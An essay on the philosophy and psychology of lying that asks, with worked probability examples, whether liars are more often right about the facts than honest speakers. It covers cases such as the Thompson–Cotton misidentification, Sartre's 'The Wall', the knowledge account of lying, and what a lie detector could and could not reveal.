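# Do liars know the truth more reliably than honest speakers, and what would a lie detector gain from it?

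## Lies, honest mistakes and what a lie detector reads

A speaker is honest, in the narrow sense used here, when he says what he believes, and accurate when what he says is true. Honesty and accuracy usually go together, but police see plenty of cases where they don't.

A suspect who spent Friday night breaking into a warehouse and tells the detective that he was at his sister's knows that his statement is false. An honest witness can also say something false, but believe it. In July 1984 a man broke into the North Carolina apartment of a student, Jennifer Thompson, and raped her. During the attack she studied his hairline and looked for scars and tattoos so that she could identify him later. As Thompson recalled in *I Was Certain, but I Was Wrong* (2000), she picked Ronald Cotton out of a series of police photographs and then out of a lineup, and felt sure both times. Juries convicted Cotton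 in January 1985 and again in November 1987, according to the Innocence Project's *Ronald Cotton*. Before the second trial she saw the real attacker, a prisoner named Bobby Poole, in court and said she had never seen him in her life. DNA tests cleared Cotton in 1995, after he had served ten and a half years.

The suspect and the witness both gave the police a false statement, but only the suspect knew the right answer. This contrast suggests that liars may be right about the matter more often than honest speakers are. If so, a machine that could spot lies might also lead a listener to the truth. Whether these claims are true depends on some distinctions that everyday talk about lying tends to blur.

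### Belief, truth and knowledge

An assertion is a statement that a speaker puts forward as true and takes responsibility for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) includes statements made in Morse code, by smoke signals or with a nod of the head, since convention gives all of these a meaning. Faking a limp to deceive someone is not lying, because a limp has no conventional meaning. An actor's lines are statements but not assertions, because he doesn't vouch for them.

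A sincere assertion is one the speaker believes, and a lie is one the speaker believes to be false. The most widely accepted definition of lying also requires that the liar intend the listener to believe the assertion, but philosophers dispute whether this or any other further condition is necessary. Of these conditions, the speaker's own belief is the one that matters for comparing liars with honest speakers.

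A statement is true if it matches the world, whatever the speaker's state of mind. Augustine argued in *On Lying* (about 395) that a person can say something false without lying if he thinks it true, and can lie while saying something true if he thinks it false. The communication researcher Timothy Levine (2014) similarly defines honest communication as communication without deceptive purpose, whether or not it is accurate.

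A speaker can have a correct belief without knowing that it is true. Suppose a passer-by who saw nothing of the warehouse burglary picks out the suspect's photograph because he looks like an uncle she dislikes. The suspect is guilty, but she doesn't know that, because her belief is correct only by luck. Philosophers have argued at length about what must be added to true belief to make knowledge, but few would say that a lucky guess is enough. Augustine finds fault with the person who "thinks he knows what he knows not, even though it should be true", though he does not call that person a liar.

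### Four combinations, and one thing that fits none of them

A speaker is either sincere or lying, and his belief about what he asserts is either right or mistaken. That gives four cases.

| | The speaker's belief is right | The speaker's belief is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| **Sincere** | True statement. Cotton says that he is innocent. | False statement, an honest mistake. Thompson says that Cotton attacked her. |
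| **Lying** | False statement, the ordinary lie. The suspect says that he was at his sister's. | True statement, a true lie. A prisoner invents a hiding place for a comrade, who turns out to be there. |

The prisoner comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's short story "The Wall" (1937), set in the Spanish Civil War. The Fascists have condemned Pablo Ibbieta to death, but they offer to spare him if he gives up his comrade Ramon Gris. Ibbieta believes that Gris is hiding with his cousins outside the city. To make fools of his captors, he tells them that Gris is in the cemetery. But Gris has quarrelled with a cousin and moved to the cemetery. The soldiers find him there, and the Fascists let Ibbieta live.

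Ibbieta's statement was true, but on the traditional definition he still lied. The lie was true because his belief was out of date and the hiding place he invented happened to be the real one. If Gris had moved to some third address, Ibbieta would have been just as wrong about the cousins, but "he is in the cemetery" would have been an ordinary false lie. In the table, then, a liar's belief counts as right when what he asserts is false, even if he has no idea what the truth is.

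Real statements are hard to sort into the four cells. Helen O'Neill of the Associated Press writes that Cotton mixed up his dates and that his alibis didn't check out, which hurt his case. A wrong alibi from someone who mixed up his dates is an honest mistake, but a detective who has only the alibi and the facts can't distinguish it from the warehouse suspect's lie.

Some assertions belong in none of the cells. Frankfurt (1988), in *On Bullshit*, defines bullshit as what a speaker says without caring whether it is true. He illustrates this with an anecdote in which Fania Pascal, in hospital after a tonsil operation, tells Ludwig Wittgenstein that she feels like a dog that has been run over. Wittgenstein replies in disgust that she doesn't know what such a dog feels like. She wasn't lying, since she did feel bad. Frankfurt reads Wittgenstein as disgusted that she wasn't even trying to get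 the description right. A liar has to keep track of what he believes is true in order to avoid saying it, whereas a bullshitter picks whatever words suit his purpose, and they may turn out to be true.

The table sorts assertions by whether they agree with the speaker's belief. That test works poorly for bullshit, where the speaker's beliefs don't guide what he says, so the table excludes it. Counting bullshit as lying will make liars look worse informed than they are, because many bullshitters never had a view on the matter, and counting it as sincere speech will do the same to honest speakers.

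### Two different checks

Here, "lie detector" means any method that tests whether a statement matches the speaker's belief, including the polygraph, which records bodily reactions such as pulse and sweating. For now, it is simplest to imagine one that never errs. The economist David Friedman explains that such a device would tell a buyer whether a supplier believed his own claims about a product, but not whether the product was as good as he claimed. Witnesses in court could still say false things, as long as they believed them.

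A perfect lie detector would have shown that Thompson was sincere when she named Cotton, and again when she said that Poole was a stranger to her. She later told an interviewer, in an exchange that PBS published, that when she saw the two men in the same courtroom, the idea that she had the wrong man "never entered my head". A jury that took the lie detector's readings as proof would have convicted an innocent man with even more confidence.

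A fact-checker, by contrast, compares the statement with the world and can ignore the speaker. In the table, a lie detector separates the top row from the bottom row, while a fact-checker separates one diagonal from the other. Cotton's plea of innocence and Ibbieta's tale about the cemetery are true, and Thompson's identification and the suspect's alibi are false. Placing a statement in its cell takes both results, because either one alone leaves two cells possible.

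In politics, people can consider a speaker honest even when many of his claims are false. Fact-checkers attributed more than 30,000 false or misleading claims to Donald Trump during his first presidency, yet 75% of Republicans called him honest in an NBC poll of April 2018. In *When liars are considered honest*, Lewandowsky, Garcia and colleagues (2024) suggest that his supporters were judging his sincerity. His claim that vaccines cause autism is false, but he may believe it. They offer this as a possible explanation and leave testing it to future research. Neither figure counts lies, because the 30,000 claims also include honest mistakes and, presumably, a good deal of bullshit, and the poll records only voters' opinions of Trump.

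A lie detector also misses deception that uses true statements. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her old boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. She believes what she says, so a detector that compares her words with her beliefs finds no mismatch. By Levine's definition she isn't honest, because she means to mislead, but her assertion is still sincere and belongs in the top row.

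Comparing a statement with "the speaker's belief" is also difficult because people don't always have one clear belief. In *Truth Serum, Liar Serum*, Jessica Pepp discusses a British professor whose hiring decisions reveal a deep-seated but unconscious conviction that British degrees are superior. When she weighs the evidence, she concludes that foreign degrees are just as good. Then, hoping to fend off funding cuts, she tells a newspaper that British universities are the best in the world. Pepp thinks the professor is clearly being untruthful, although deep down she believes what she said. A detector would pass the statement if it picked up the conviction behind her hiring, but flag it if it picked up her considered judgement.

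Another of Pepp's cases involves mistaken identity. Sue sees a man on the bus with a bag of beach gear and concludes that he is skipping work. She doesn't realize that the man is Tom, her rival. Later, to damage Tom, she tells their boss that he has gone to the beach, though she has just seen him at his desk. In a sense, Sue believes what she told the boss, because she believes it of the man on the bus, but Pepp still counts her as lying. A suspect's account of his Friday night will rarely be this complicated, but anyone who builds or tests a lie detector has to decide which mental state counts as the belief, and Pepp's cases suggest that no simple rule will always give the intuitive answer.

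### The hypothesis and its two readings

Here, the "asymmetry hypothesis" is the claim that liars know the truth more reliably than honest speakers. It can mean two different things.

On one reading, the question compares lies with honest mistakes by how often the speaker knows whether his own statement is true. Someone who makes an honest mistake believes a falsehood, so he doesn't know that it is false. Honest mistakes therefore score zero by definition, and lies score higher if even one liar knows that his statement is false. The warehouse suspect knew and Thompson did not, but nobody needs to study liars to establish that people who are wrong don't know that they are wrong.

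The other reading compares lies with all sincere assertions, many of which are true. Let *h* be the probability that a sincere assertion is true, and *m* the probability that a lie is false, which equals the probability that the liar's belief about it is right. The hypothesis is that *m* is greater than *h*. This version could easily be wrong, and it is the one worth arguing about.

Some invented numbers illustrate how far the readings can diverge. Suppose that 90 of 100 lies are false, that the liar knew the statement was false in all 90 cases, and that 95 of 100 sincere assertions are true. Liars then knew the truth value of their statements 90% of the time, against 0% for the speakers who made the five honest mistakes. But liars do worse than honest speakers as a whole, with *m* at 0.90 and *h* at 0.95. The suspect and the witness at the start of this section make the hypothesis look plausible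 largely because the honest speaker was chosen for being wrong.

Other observations are also neutral, though they seem to favour liars. The philosophy paper *Lying more or less* notes that when speakers outright disbelieve what they say, their assertions are mostly false. That suggests a high *m* but leaves *h* open, because sincere assertions may be true at least as often as these are false. Frankfurt holds that nobody can lie "unless he thinks he knows the truth". That may be right, but honest speakers can also think they know the truth, as Thompson did.

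The definition of lying can also bias the comparison. On what Marsili calls the knowledge account of lying, a speaker lies only if he knows that his statement is false. Nobody can know something that isn't true, so every lie would be false and *m* would equal 1, however poorly informed would-be deceivers are. Ibbieta's statement would not count as a lie, because he merely believed that Gris was somewhere else.

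## Whether lying requires knowing the truth

If lying requires knowing that the statement is false, *m* is 1 by definition, and *h* is lower because people sincerely assert falsehoods every day. The asymmetry hypothesis then follows without any study of liars.

The definition behind this argument is old. In *Lying*, Marsili finds a version of it in a 1586 treatise by Martyn Coignet, and something similar in Sartre's remarks on bad faith: "A man does not lie about what he is ignorant of." Philosophers, chiefly John Turri, Matthew Benton and Ben Holguín, began to defend the idea in detail only in the past decade or so.

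### The case for the knowledge account

Most philosophers instead hold the belief account, on which a liar need only believe that his statement is false. The knowledge account requires him to know that it is false. As Benton states them in *Lying, Belief, and Knowledge*, both accounts require the speaker to assert something to a listener and to intend to present himself as believing it, or perhaps as knowing it. Benton doesn't require an intention to deceive. Suppose a headmaster has caught a student cheating, and the student denies it to his face because a denial carries a lighter punishment than a confession. The student lies on both accounts, even though he fools nobody.

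The main argument that lying requires knowing the truth starts from the rule that you should assert something only if you know it, which many philosophers think governs assertion. The rule would explain why "it is raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds absurd, and why "How do you know?" is a fair reply to almost any assertion. Benton argues that if the rule is right, people present themselves as knowing what they assert, and listeners who trust them think they have gained knowledge. Lying is then the reverse of proper assertion, because the honest speaker says what he knows and the liar says the opposite of what he knows. Turri sees an "elegant simplicity and pleasing symmetry" in this view.

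Turri also tries to derive the account from the rule. He suggests that lying is cheating at assertion, and that to cheat is to break a rule knowingly. Since the rule is to assert only what you know, a liar knowingly asserts something he doesn't know. Marsili replies that this doesn't establish the account. A gambler with a hunch that a certain horse will win might flatly announce that it will. He knows that he doesn't know this, so he knowingly breaks the rule, but he believes what he says and isn't lying. Holguín closes the gap by adding the premise that a liar asserts the negation of what he ought to have asserted. Marsili objects that this premise just restates the knowledge account. He adds that the whole line of argument can persuade only people who accept the rule, and many philosophers don't.

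Benton has a separate argument, based on a case that the belief account seems to get wrong. A writer has researched every claim in a long non-fiction book and believes each of them. Because she knows that she is fallible and that the book is long, she also believes that at least one claim is false. Suppose she asserts all the claims together, as one conjunction, and one of them is false. On the belief account she has lied, because she has asserted something she believes to be false, which seems absurd. On the knowledge account she hasn't lied, because she believes that the conjunction is false but doesn't know it.

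This works only if she doesn't know that the book contains an error. If the book makes enough claims, her evidence for this could be better than the evidence for most things people ordinarily say they know. If she does know, the knowledge account needs another explanation of why she isn't lying, and defenders of the belief account could presumably use it too. Benton's explanation is that she asserts the conjunction only as a way of asserting its parts, each of which she believes.

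### Pinocchio and his twins

Marsili's counterexamples adapt the New Evil Demon, a thought experiment from epistemology in which a demon gives a person experiences exactly like those of someone in the real world. The victim's beliefs seem as reasonable as anyone's, though she knows nothing about her surroundings.

In Marsili's version, Pinocchio sees Lucignolo steal an apple from a classmate, Berlicche. When Berlicche comes looking for it, Pinocchio tells him that Eugenio took it. Pinocchio has a twin, Malocchio, who lives in a demon's world. Malocchio has the same experiences, forms the same belief and tells his own Berlicche the same story. Both boys seem to have lied, and for the same spiteful reasons. But only Pinocchio knew that his statement was false, so on the knowledge account only he lied.

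Marsili also gives an example without a demon. Pinocchio owes Lucignolo 15 liras. He knows that he has 20 in a hidden pocket, but says that he doesn't have 15 on him. Another twin, Bucocchio, says the same in the same situation, but some of his coins have fallen through a hole in his pocket without his noticing. If he has lost more than five liras, his statement is true, so he has told a true lie. If he has lost fewer, his statement is false, and his belief that he has the money is correct only because so few coins happened to fall out. Many philosophers would deny that such a lucky belief is knowledge. Marsili leaves the number of lost coins open so that the example also works for readers who think that a lie must be false, since they can assume that Bucocchio still has the money.

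The two versions also have opposite effects on *m* in the asymmetry hypothesis. The Bucocchio who still has 15 liras raises it, and the one who has lost them lowers it, although neither boy knows about the hole.

In reply to cases like these, Holguín suggests that when one person deserves criticism for an act, anyone in the same mental state deserves some criticism too. We may therefore blame Malocchio because his mental state matches a liar's, and mistake this for a judgement that he lied. Marsili answers that "some" criticism is too little, since the twins seem equally guilty of the same thing. If Holguín strengthened the principle to "the same" criticism, he would have to treat attempted murder exactly like murder, which is at least controversial.

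Marsili's next case doesn't rely on identical minds. A superstitious Pinocchio hears at a séance that his late Grandpa Joe left all his money to a woman, and he becomes convinced that she is Auntie Sue. When Auntie Sue rings to ask about the will, he tells her out of spite that everything went to charity. His twin Auntocchio gives her the same answer after a notary has confirmed that she inherits. Both seem to have lied. But Auntocchio knew that she inherits, while Pinocchio believed it on terrible evidence and was right by luck. Because the twins have had quite different experiences, a principle about matching minds doesn't apply to them.

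The case of the will is the most informative of these for comparing liars with honest speakers, because only the medium in it is unusual. People believe many things because of gossip, guesswork or prejudice, and they can lie about those things as easily as about what they have seen for themselves.

A defender of the knowledge account can still say that Pinocchio tried to lie and failed. Benton takes this view of a man who believes the grocer is closed but tells a friend it's open, to waste his time. The friend finds it open and does his shopping. Benton says the man did something wrong, since he asserted what he took himself not to know, but did not necessarily lie. This seems reasonable when the statement turns out to be true, but much less so for Pinocchio. He told his aunt a falsehood, believed it to be false and meant to hurt her, so it is hard to see how his attempt to lie failed.

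Holguín says that our intuitions about such cases mislead us. He classes some of the cases as bullshit, including those in which speakers know that they don't know the answer. An example is a cook who is fairly sure he put nutmeg in the curry and tells a guest he didn't. Marsili objects that Holguín has to reject too many intuitions. Knowledge requires truth, firm belief, good evidence and some protection from luck, and each requirement produces counterexamples that need their own explanation. A definition of an ordinary word should fit how people use it, and the belief account does this with far less explaining away, although it too needs an adjustment to cover the unsure cook.

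### Asking people whether a lie must be false

If intuitions are the evidence, it matters whose they are. Several psychological experiments have tested one part of the knowledge account, that a lie must be false. Nobody can know that a true statement is false, so if the ordinary word "lie" covers some true statements, the knowledge account doesn't capture it. But showing that people require lies to be false wouldn't confirm the account, because they might still not care whether the liar knew.

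Turri and Turri, in *The Truth about Lying* (2015), tested a modern version of Sartre's story on 170 people living in the United States. Jacob's friend Mary has posted evidence of government corruption online, and federal agents come to Jacob looking for her. He thinks she is at her brother's house, so he says she's at the grocery store to protect her. She is at the store, and the agents arrest her there. Other participants read a version in which Jacob honestly says she's at her brother's, and is wrong. Some participants judged whether Jacob lied, and others whether he told the truth. When he was dishonest but accidentally right, 78% said that he lied or that he didn't tell the truth, compared with 8% when he was honest but wrong.

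Turri and Turri suspected that this apparently clear support for the belief account arose because people had answered from Jacob's point of view, or had called him a liar to avoid seeming to excuse his intentions. They gave 167 new participants four descriptions to choose from: Jacob tried to tell the truth and succeeded, tried to tell the truth and failed, tried to lie and succeeded, or tried to lie and failed. Of those who read that he meant to deceive but said something true, 88% said he had tried to lie and failed, and 5% said he had succeeded. When his dishonest statement was false, 95% said he had succeeded in lying.

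In a third experiment, 80 people chose between "actually did lie" and "only thinks he lied", rather than between success and failure. Just before choosing, they had to mark Jacob's statement as objectively true or false. Ninety per cent said that he actually lied when his statement was false, compared with 10% when it was true.

Alex Wiegmann, Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann replied in 2016 that such questions push people towards the facts of the case. A reader asked whether Jacob succeeded or failed at lying will look for something that went wrong, and the obvious candidate is that Mary was at the store. Wiegmann and his colleagues ran further studies and concluded that a statement doesn't have to be false to count as a lie in the ordinary sense. Marsili agrees with them. He reports that people in the Wiegmann study consistently judged that a speaker who tried to lie but said something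 true had still lied, and he blames the earlier mixed results on flawed questions.

Turri and Turri, in *Lying, Fast and Slow* (2019), then ran five more experiments with different methods. In one, people judged under time pressure whether characters in short stories had lied. In a typical story, Samantha's boss asked where her colleague Allen was. Samantha thought he was taking an extra coffee break but said he was meeting a client. The 47 people included in the analysis called such statements lies 90% of the time on average when they were false and 59% of the time when they were true. Judgements also took about a fifth of a second longer when the statement was true.

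The stories made it explicit whether the statement was true, which could have prompted participants to use that information. The next experiment left it out. Its 125 participants also had to think for at least thirty seconds, knowing that they might have to justify their answers. Some read about Karen, who thinks that her children swam in a neighbour's pool while he was away and tells him that they didn't. The results barely changed, with 94% calling the false statements lies and 58% calling the true ones lies.

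Two of the remaining experiments had similar results. In one, the answer options were designed to stop participants from simply taking the speaker's point of view, and participants tended not to call true statements lies. In the other, participants classified statements without prompting and called false ones lies more often than true ones. In the last experiment, people who heard that a speaker was "lying" strongly inferred that his statement was false. That inference is sensible whether or not falsity is part of the word's meaning. Anyone who thinks that liars are usually right about the facts (that *m* is high) will draw it.

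The wording of the question clearly makes a large difference. When asked for a plain yes or no, most people counted a true statement as a lie if the speaker believed it to be false, even in the experiments by Turri and Turri. When people could instead answer that the speaker tried to lie and failed, hardly anyone called it a lie. Turri and Turri ended up with a more modest claim than they started with. They now think that falsity may be central to typical lies but missing from a few, which would include Ibbieta's, roughly as flight is typical of birds but missing in penguins.

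These experiments did not test whether lying requires knowledge, because the stories varied whether the speaker was right but not how he came by his belief. Pinocchio's remark to Auntie Sue was false, so it would meet the strictest requirement of falsity in these experiments, but he didn't know what was in the will.

### What changes with the definition

An example shows why the choice of definition matters. Suppose 100 people each assert something they believe to be false, and 70 of them know the truth, 10 are right by luck, as Pinocchio was, and 20 are mistaken, as Ibbieta was.

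| Definition of a lie | Number of lies | *m* | Insincere assertions that aren't lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker believes that it is false | 100 | 0.80 | 0 |
| He believes that it is false, and it is | 80 | 1 | 20 |
| He knows that it is false | 70 | 1 | 30 |

The knowledge account raises *m* from 0.80 to 1 by excluding from the liars the thirty people who didn't know the truth, without anyone becoming better informed. Those thirty still said what they didn't believe, so they need another name, such as "failed liars."

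A lie detector flags all 100, whichever definition of lying we use. Twenty of the flagged statements are true, so a listener who reasons that liars know the truth, and therefore that every flagged statement is false, will be wrong one time in five. Adopting a stricter definition of lying won't help him, because the machine will still flag the same statements. A machine that detected lies in the stricter sense would have to determine both whether each statement was true and how the speaker had formed his belief. Turri and Turri, who think that lies must be false, suggest calling the existing devices dishonesty detectors.

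The same trick would work for honest speakers. If only people who say what they know counted as honest, *h* would be 1 too, and Thompson's testimony against Cotton would not count as honest. The short argument gets its result by requiring knowledge for lying but only belief for honesty. A fair comparison applies the same standard to both, as the belief account does.

A definition of lying can settle whether Ibbieta should be called a liar, and perhaps what sort of blame he deserves. But we need evidence to find out how often people are right about the things they try to mislead others about.

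### The listener's side

A listener who catches a false statement has to work out whether it was a lie or an honest mistake. In *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, the logician Hans van Ditmarsch (2011) treats lying as an action that changes what listeners believe, and defines it by the speaker's belief alone. He distinguishes lying from bluffing, in which the speaker has no belief either way.

Van Ditmarsch observes that a listener who has only beliefs can't tell a lie from a mistake. He will think the speaker mistaken if he believes that the statement is false but the speaker believes it, and a liar if he believes that the speaker disbelieves it. But he may be wrong about the facts, the speaker's mind or both. For example, a juror who heard Cotton's muddled alibi could have been quite sure that it was a lie.

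Things are different if the listener already knows something, as in a number puzzle that van Ditmarsch analyses. Anne and Bill each hear a whole number, zero or higher, whispered in their ear. The two numbers differ by one, and both players know the rules. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3.

Suppose Anne opens by claiming to know Bill's number. Only a player with 0 could know that at the start, since the other number would have to be 1. Bill has 3, so he knows that Anne has 2 or 4 and can't know his number. He also knows that she is aware of this, so he can conclude that she is lying rather than mistaken.

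Now suppose that Anne first says honestly that she doesn't know Bill's number, and Bill then lies that he knows hers. Anne has 2, so she thinks that Bill has 1 or 3. If he had 1, he would have known that she had 0 or 2, and he could have ruled out 0 from her first statement. So she believes him, concludes that he has 1 and announces that she knows his number.

Bill can tell that this is an honest mistake, and he can work out Anne's number from it. If she had 4, she would have expected him to have 3 or 5. He couldn't have known her number with either, so she wouldn't have believed him. She must therefore have 2. Bill has now learned the truth from a sincere speaker's false statement, and his claim to know her number, which was a lie when he made it, has become true.

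Bill can do this because he knows from the rules what Anne could know, whereas a detective questioning the warehouse suspect has no such rules.

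## Why liars might know better than honest speakers, and why they might not

A detective who catches a suspect lying usually can't tell what the suspect could have known, so he has to rely on how often liars' beliefs are right in general. If they are right more often than honest speakers' beliefs, so that *m* is greater than *h*, there must be a reason. The way to find it is to start with a case where nothing would make the two rates differ.

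### The neutral case

Suppose 1,000 people each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a certain shop was open last Sunday, and 800 of them believe the right answer. If 300 people lie for reasons unrelated to whether they are right, about 240 of them and 560 of the 700 honest speakers have correct beliefs. So 80% of the lies are false and 80% of the sincere answers are true, and *m* equals *h* however many people lie.

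For *m* to exceed *h* on a yes-or-no question, people with correct beliefs must lie more often than people with mistaken ones. Being right can't by itself prompt a person to lie, because he can't tell by introspection which of his beliefs are mistaken. Some other factor must make well-informed people more likely to lie, such as the subject they lie about, what they want to be true or how sure they are.

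When a question has many possible answers, liars can seem better informed than honest speakers even if they are not. Suppose that prisoners each have a belief about which of ten houses a fugitive is hiding in, and 80% of them are right. Those who answer honestly tell the truth 80% of the time. A liar who names one of the other nine houses at random says something true only if his belief is wrong and he happens to pick the right house, which has a probability of about 2%. His lies are false about 98% of the time, though he is no better informed than the honest prisoners, and the guards can rule out only the house he names. The comparisons below therefore use only claims that are either true or false, where a liar asserts the opposite of what he believes.

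### Lies about oneself

The simplest reason to expect liars to be well informed is that many lies are about the liar's own acts, feelings and plans. *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars* (Stokke and Fallis, 2025) gives the example of Jerry, who would rather watch television at home than accept his friend Ben's dinner invitation, so he says he is having dinner with his mother. Jerry can hardly be wrong about whether he has that plan, just as the warehouse suspect can hardly be wrong about whether he spent Friday night in the warehouse. Honest people talk about themselves too, but they also talk about history, the economy and strangers they have seen once, and they can more easily be wrong about those.

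Suppose that everyone, honest or not, is right about their own affairs 98% of the time and about everything else 80% of the time. If 80% of lies but only 40% of sincere assertions are about the speaker's own affairs, then the beliefs behind lies are right about 94% of the time (*m* = 0.94) and those behind sincere assertions about 87% of the time (*h* = 0.87).

This gap comes entirely from the choice of subject. On any one subject, liars and honest speakers are equally likely to know the truth, so a listener who already knows what the conversation is about learns nothing more from the overall figures. Thompson was identifying a stranger, so a fairer comparison for the warehouse suspect is an honest man who says where he spent his own Friday night, and he is nearly always right too. The argument also fails if honest people talk about themselves as much as liars do, and diaries that record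 only lies can't show whether they do.

Frankfurt would question whether people are especially reliable about themselves. He thinks some people who lose faith in objective truth try to be sincere instead, as if they could at least describe themselves correctly. He finds nothing in theory or experience to suggest that the truth about ourselves is the easiest to know, and calls our natures "elusively insubstantial". That seems right about character and many feelings, since a man who insists that he has got over his divorce may be mistaken. It is much less convincing about Jerry's plans for the evening. Past acts fall somewhere in between, since people forget ordinary days, and Cotton mixed up his dates. But a burglar is unlikely to forget a burglary, and serious lies are often about acts that were memorable for the same reason they are worth hiding.

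### Lies about what one wishes were true

A better argument for the hypothesis works even when everyone is talking about the same thing. Briciu (2021), in *Bullshit, trust, and evidence*, discusses an example of Stokke's in which Lisa and her friends are planning a fishing trip to a lake she knows nothing about. When one of them hopes that the fishing is good, Lisa, caught up in the excitement, exclaims that it is outstanding. Stokke and Briciu both regard this as bullshit, but suppose that she has talked herself into believing it, so that she is sincere. Suppose also that another friend, who caught nothing at the lake last summer, says that the fishing is outstanding because he doesn't want the trip to fall through. He wants the fishing to be good as much as Lisa does, but he doesn't believe that it is, because he has fished there.

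A person who wants others to accept a claim often wants it to be true as well, which makes it easier to believe. Someone who wishes that *p* were true but still believes it is false probably has strong evidence, whereas someone who believes *p* may be relying on little more than the wish.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Two hundred people are each planning a fishing trip to a different lake, and half of the lakes have good fishing. Among people going to a good lake, 95% believe the fishing is good, and among those going to a bad lake, 40% believe the same. All 200 tell their friends that the fishing is good.

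| What the planner believes | Lake is good | Lake is bad | Share who are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fishing is good (sincere) | 95 | 40 | 95 of 135, or 70% |
| The fishing is bad (lying) | 5 | 60 | 60 of 65, or 92% |

Everybody has the same wish and the same tendency to give in to it, but the liars do much better because the planners mostly err toward what they wish were true. Let *a* be the chance that a planner believes in good fishing when the lake is good, and *b* the chance that he does when it is bad. If the lake is equally likely to be good or bad, *h* is *a*/(*a* + *b*) and *m* is (1 − *b*)/(2 − *a* − *b*). If belief follows the facts at all, so that *a* is greater than *b*, then *m* is greater than *h* exactly when *a* + *b* is greater than 1. This means the liars do better if more than half of the planners believe the claim they would like to be true, as 135 of the 200 do here.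 If *a* were 0.95 and *b* were 0.05, the mistakes would balance and both groups would be right 95% of the time.

This result depends on the even odds. Suppose that 180 of the 200 lakes are good and that the planners are as prone to wishful thinking as before. Now 179 of them believe that the fishing is good, and 171 of these are right, or 96%. The other 21 believe that it is bad and lie about it, and 12 of these are right, or 57%. At these rates of belief, the liars lose their advantage when more than about 69% of the lakes are good. So, given wishful thinking, liars can be right more often than honest speakers among people who sell doubtful investments, and less often among people who sell decent bread.

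People also believe things because they fear them. An anxious man may be convinced he is ill and tell his family he is fine. If such men believe they are well 60% of the time when they are well and 5% of the time when they are ill, the results for the lakes are reversed. With even odds again, this time of being well or ill, those who sincerely say they are fine are right 92% of the time, while those who say so but believe they are ill are right in that belief 70% of the time.

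The argument also assumes that the liar wants his claim to be true, but he only needs somebody else to believe it. Ibbieta didn't wish that Gris were in the cemetery. Jerry doesn't want to have dinner with his mother that evening, because he wants to watch television. The argument applies best to salesmen, proud parents and politicians with a programme to defend, for whom an honest "yes" would be even better than a successful lie. It applies less well to alibis and excuses, where any advantage the liar has more likely comes from knowing his own actions.

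In this calculation, the planners' belief that the fishing is bad is reliable because it is unwelcome, not because some of them lie about it. Suppose that of the 65 planners who think the fishing is bad, only 13 lie and 52 admit it. If the decision to lie has nothing to do with who is right, 12 of the 13 liars are right, and so are 48 of the 52 who admit it, which is again 92% in both groups. The admissions raise *h* from 70% to 76% because they are sincere assertions too. A friend's reluctant admission that the lake is no good therefore deserves as much trust as the private opinion of a friend who lies about it, and we can learn it without having to detect a lie.

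Beliefs about the 2020 US election may be an example of wishes affecting sincere belief. Lewandowsky and colleagues report that in August 2023 about 70% of Republican voters still questioned the legitimacy of Joe Biden's victory, and that more than half of these doubters believed there was solid evidence against it. Some people give survey answers to show support for their side rather than to say what they think. But false beliefs about the election persisted in research under conditions known to reduce such answers, so many of the doubters were probably sincere. That fits the idea that people believe what suits them, though trust in the wrong sources would also explain it. Testing the argument itself would require finding out how often people are right when they reject a claim they wanted to be true.

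### The risk of lying on a guess

Getting caught in a lie usually has worse consequences than getting caught in a mistake. A witness may go to prison for lying under oath but may only be embarrassed by misremembering. This suggests that people will lie mainly when they are sure of the facts, while honest speakers, who have less to lose, can guess more freely. If confident beliefs are right more often than hesitant ones, *m* will be high.

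But people usually discover a lie by finding out that the statement is false. If the liar was mistaken, his statement is true, and anyone who checks it will think he was honest. The soldiers checked Ibbieta's story, and it saved his life. Someone who is only 60% sure that his claim is false sees a 40% chance that it will turn out to be true, while someone who is certain expects any check to show that it is false. Fear of exposure should therefore discourage the well-informed liar more than the doubtful one.

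A doubtful liar has another reason to hesitate if he needs his listener to end up with a false belief. Stokke and Fallis describe children who try to send a stranger the wrong way to the library for fun. If they are mistaken about where the library is, the stranger may find it and the prank will fail. Following Augustine, philosophers call lies told purely for the pleasure of deceiving "real lies". Frankfurt thinks they are rare. Most liars are more like Louise, another of Stokke and Fallis's characters, who wants to sell an umbrella to a man travelling to Chicago. She tells him that it always rains there at that time of year, although she believes the opposite. If she is wrong about the weather, she has still sold the umbrella, and the man will be able to use it.

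Risk might help *m* indirectly, by giving unsure people a reason to bullshit instead of lying. Frankfurt quotes a character in an Eric Ambler novel whose father taught him, "Never tell a lie when you can bullshit your way through." Frankfurt suggests that the father may have preferred bullshit because people punish it less harshly. They tend to shrug at it but take a lie as a personal affront. Zubia Landa (2025), in *On bullshit and lies*, likewise argues that liars have to take responsibility for what they say, while bullshitters benefit from a tolerance that may depend on context, wording and the speaker's social position. If people who don't know the facts prefer bullshit for these reasons, those who do lie will be better informed on average.

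Honest speakers can also avoid asserting things they are unsure of, by saying "I think so" or "I don't know", and every unsure person who does this raises *h*. Risk therefore makes liars more likely than honest speakers to know the truth only if liars need to be surer of the facts before they will speak. The danger of lying doesn't by itself show that they do.

### Liars who are wrong, and speakers who repeat what they hear

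Some people have reason to lie because their beliefs are mistaken. One of Briciu's examples of bullshit is a person who has come to believe long-discredited ideas and says that HIV does not cause AIDS. Suppose he works in a clinic and, to keep his job, tells patients that it does. He is lying, because he believes the opposite, but everything he tells them on the subject is true. A person who is wrong about something basic will also be wrong about much of what follows from it, so one mistaken belief can lead him to tell many lies that are true.

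Social pressure could often make liars less likely than honest speakers to believe the truth. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 people in a town correctly believe that HIV causes AIDS, and 100 deny it. Of the deniers, 40 are embarrassed and lie, saying that they accept the medical view. Only nine of the other 900 lie, perhaps to provoke a relative. Nine of the 49 liars are therefore right, so *m*, the share of liars who believe the truth, is 0.18. Of the 951 people who speak sincerely, 891 are right, so *h*, the same share for honest speakers, is 0.94. Wherever people are more ashamed of false opinions than of true ones, those with false opinions will be more likely to lie. The reverse would hold in a town where most people denied that HIV causes AIDS and punished anyone who disagreed.

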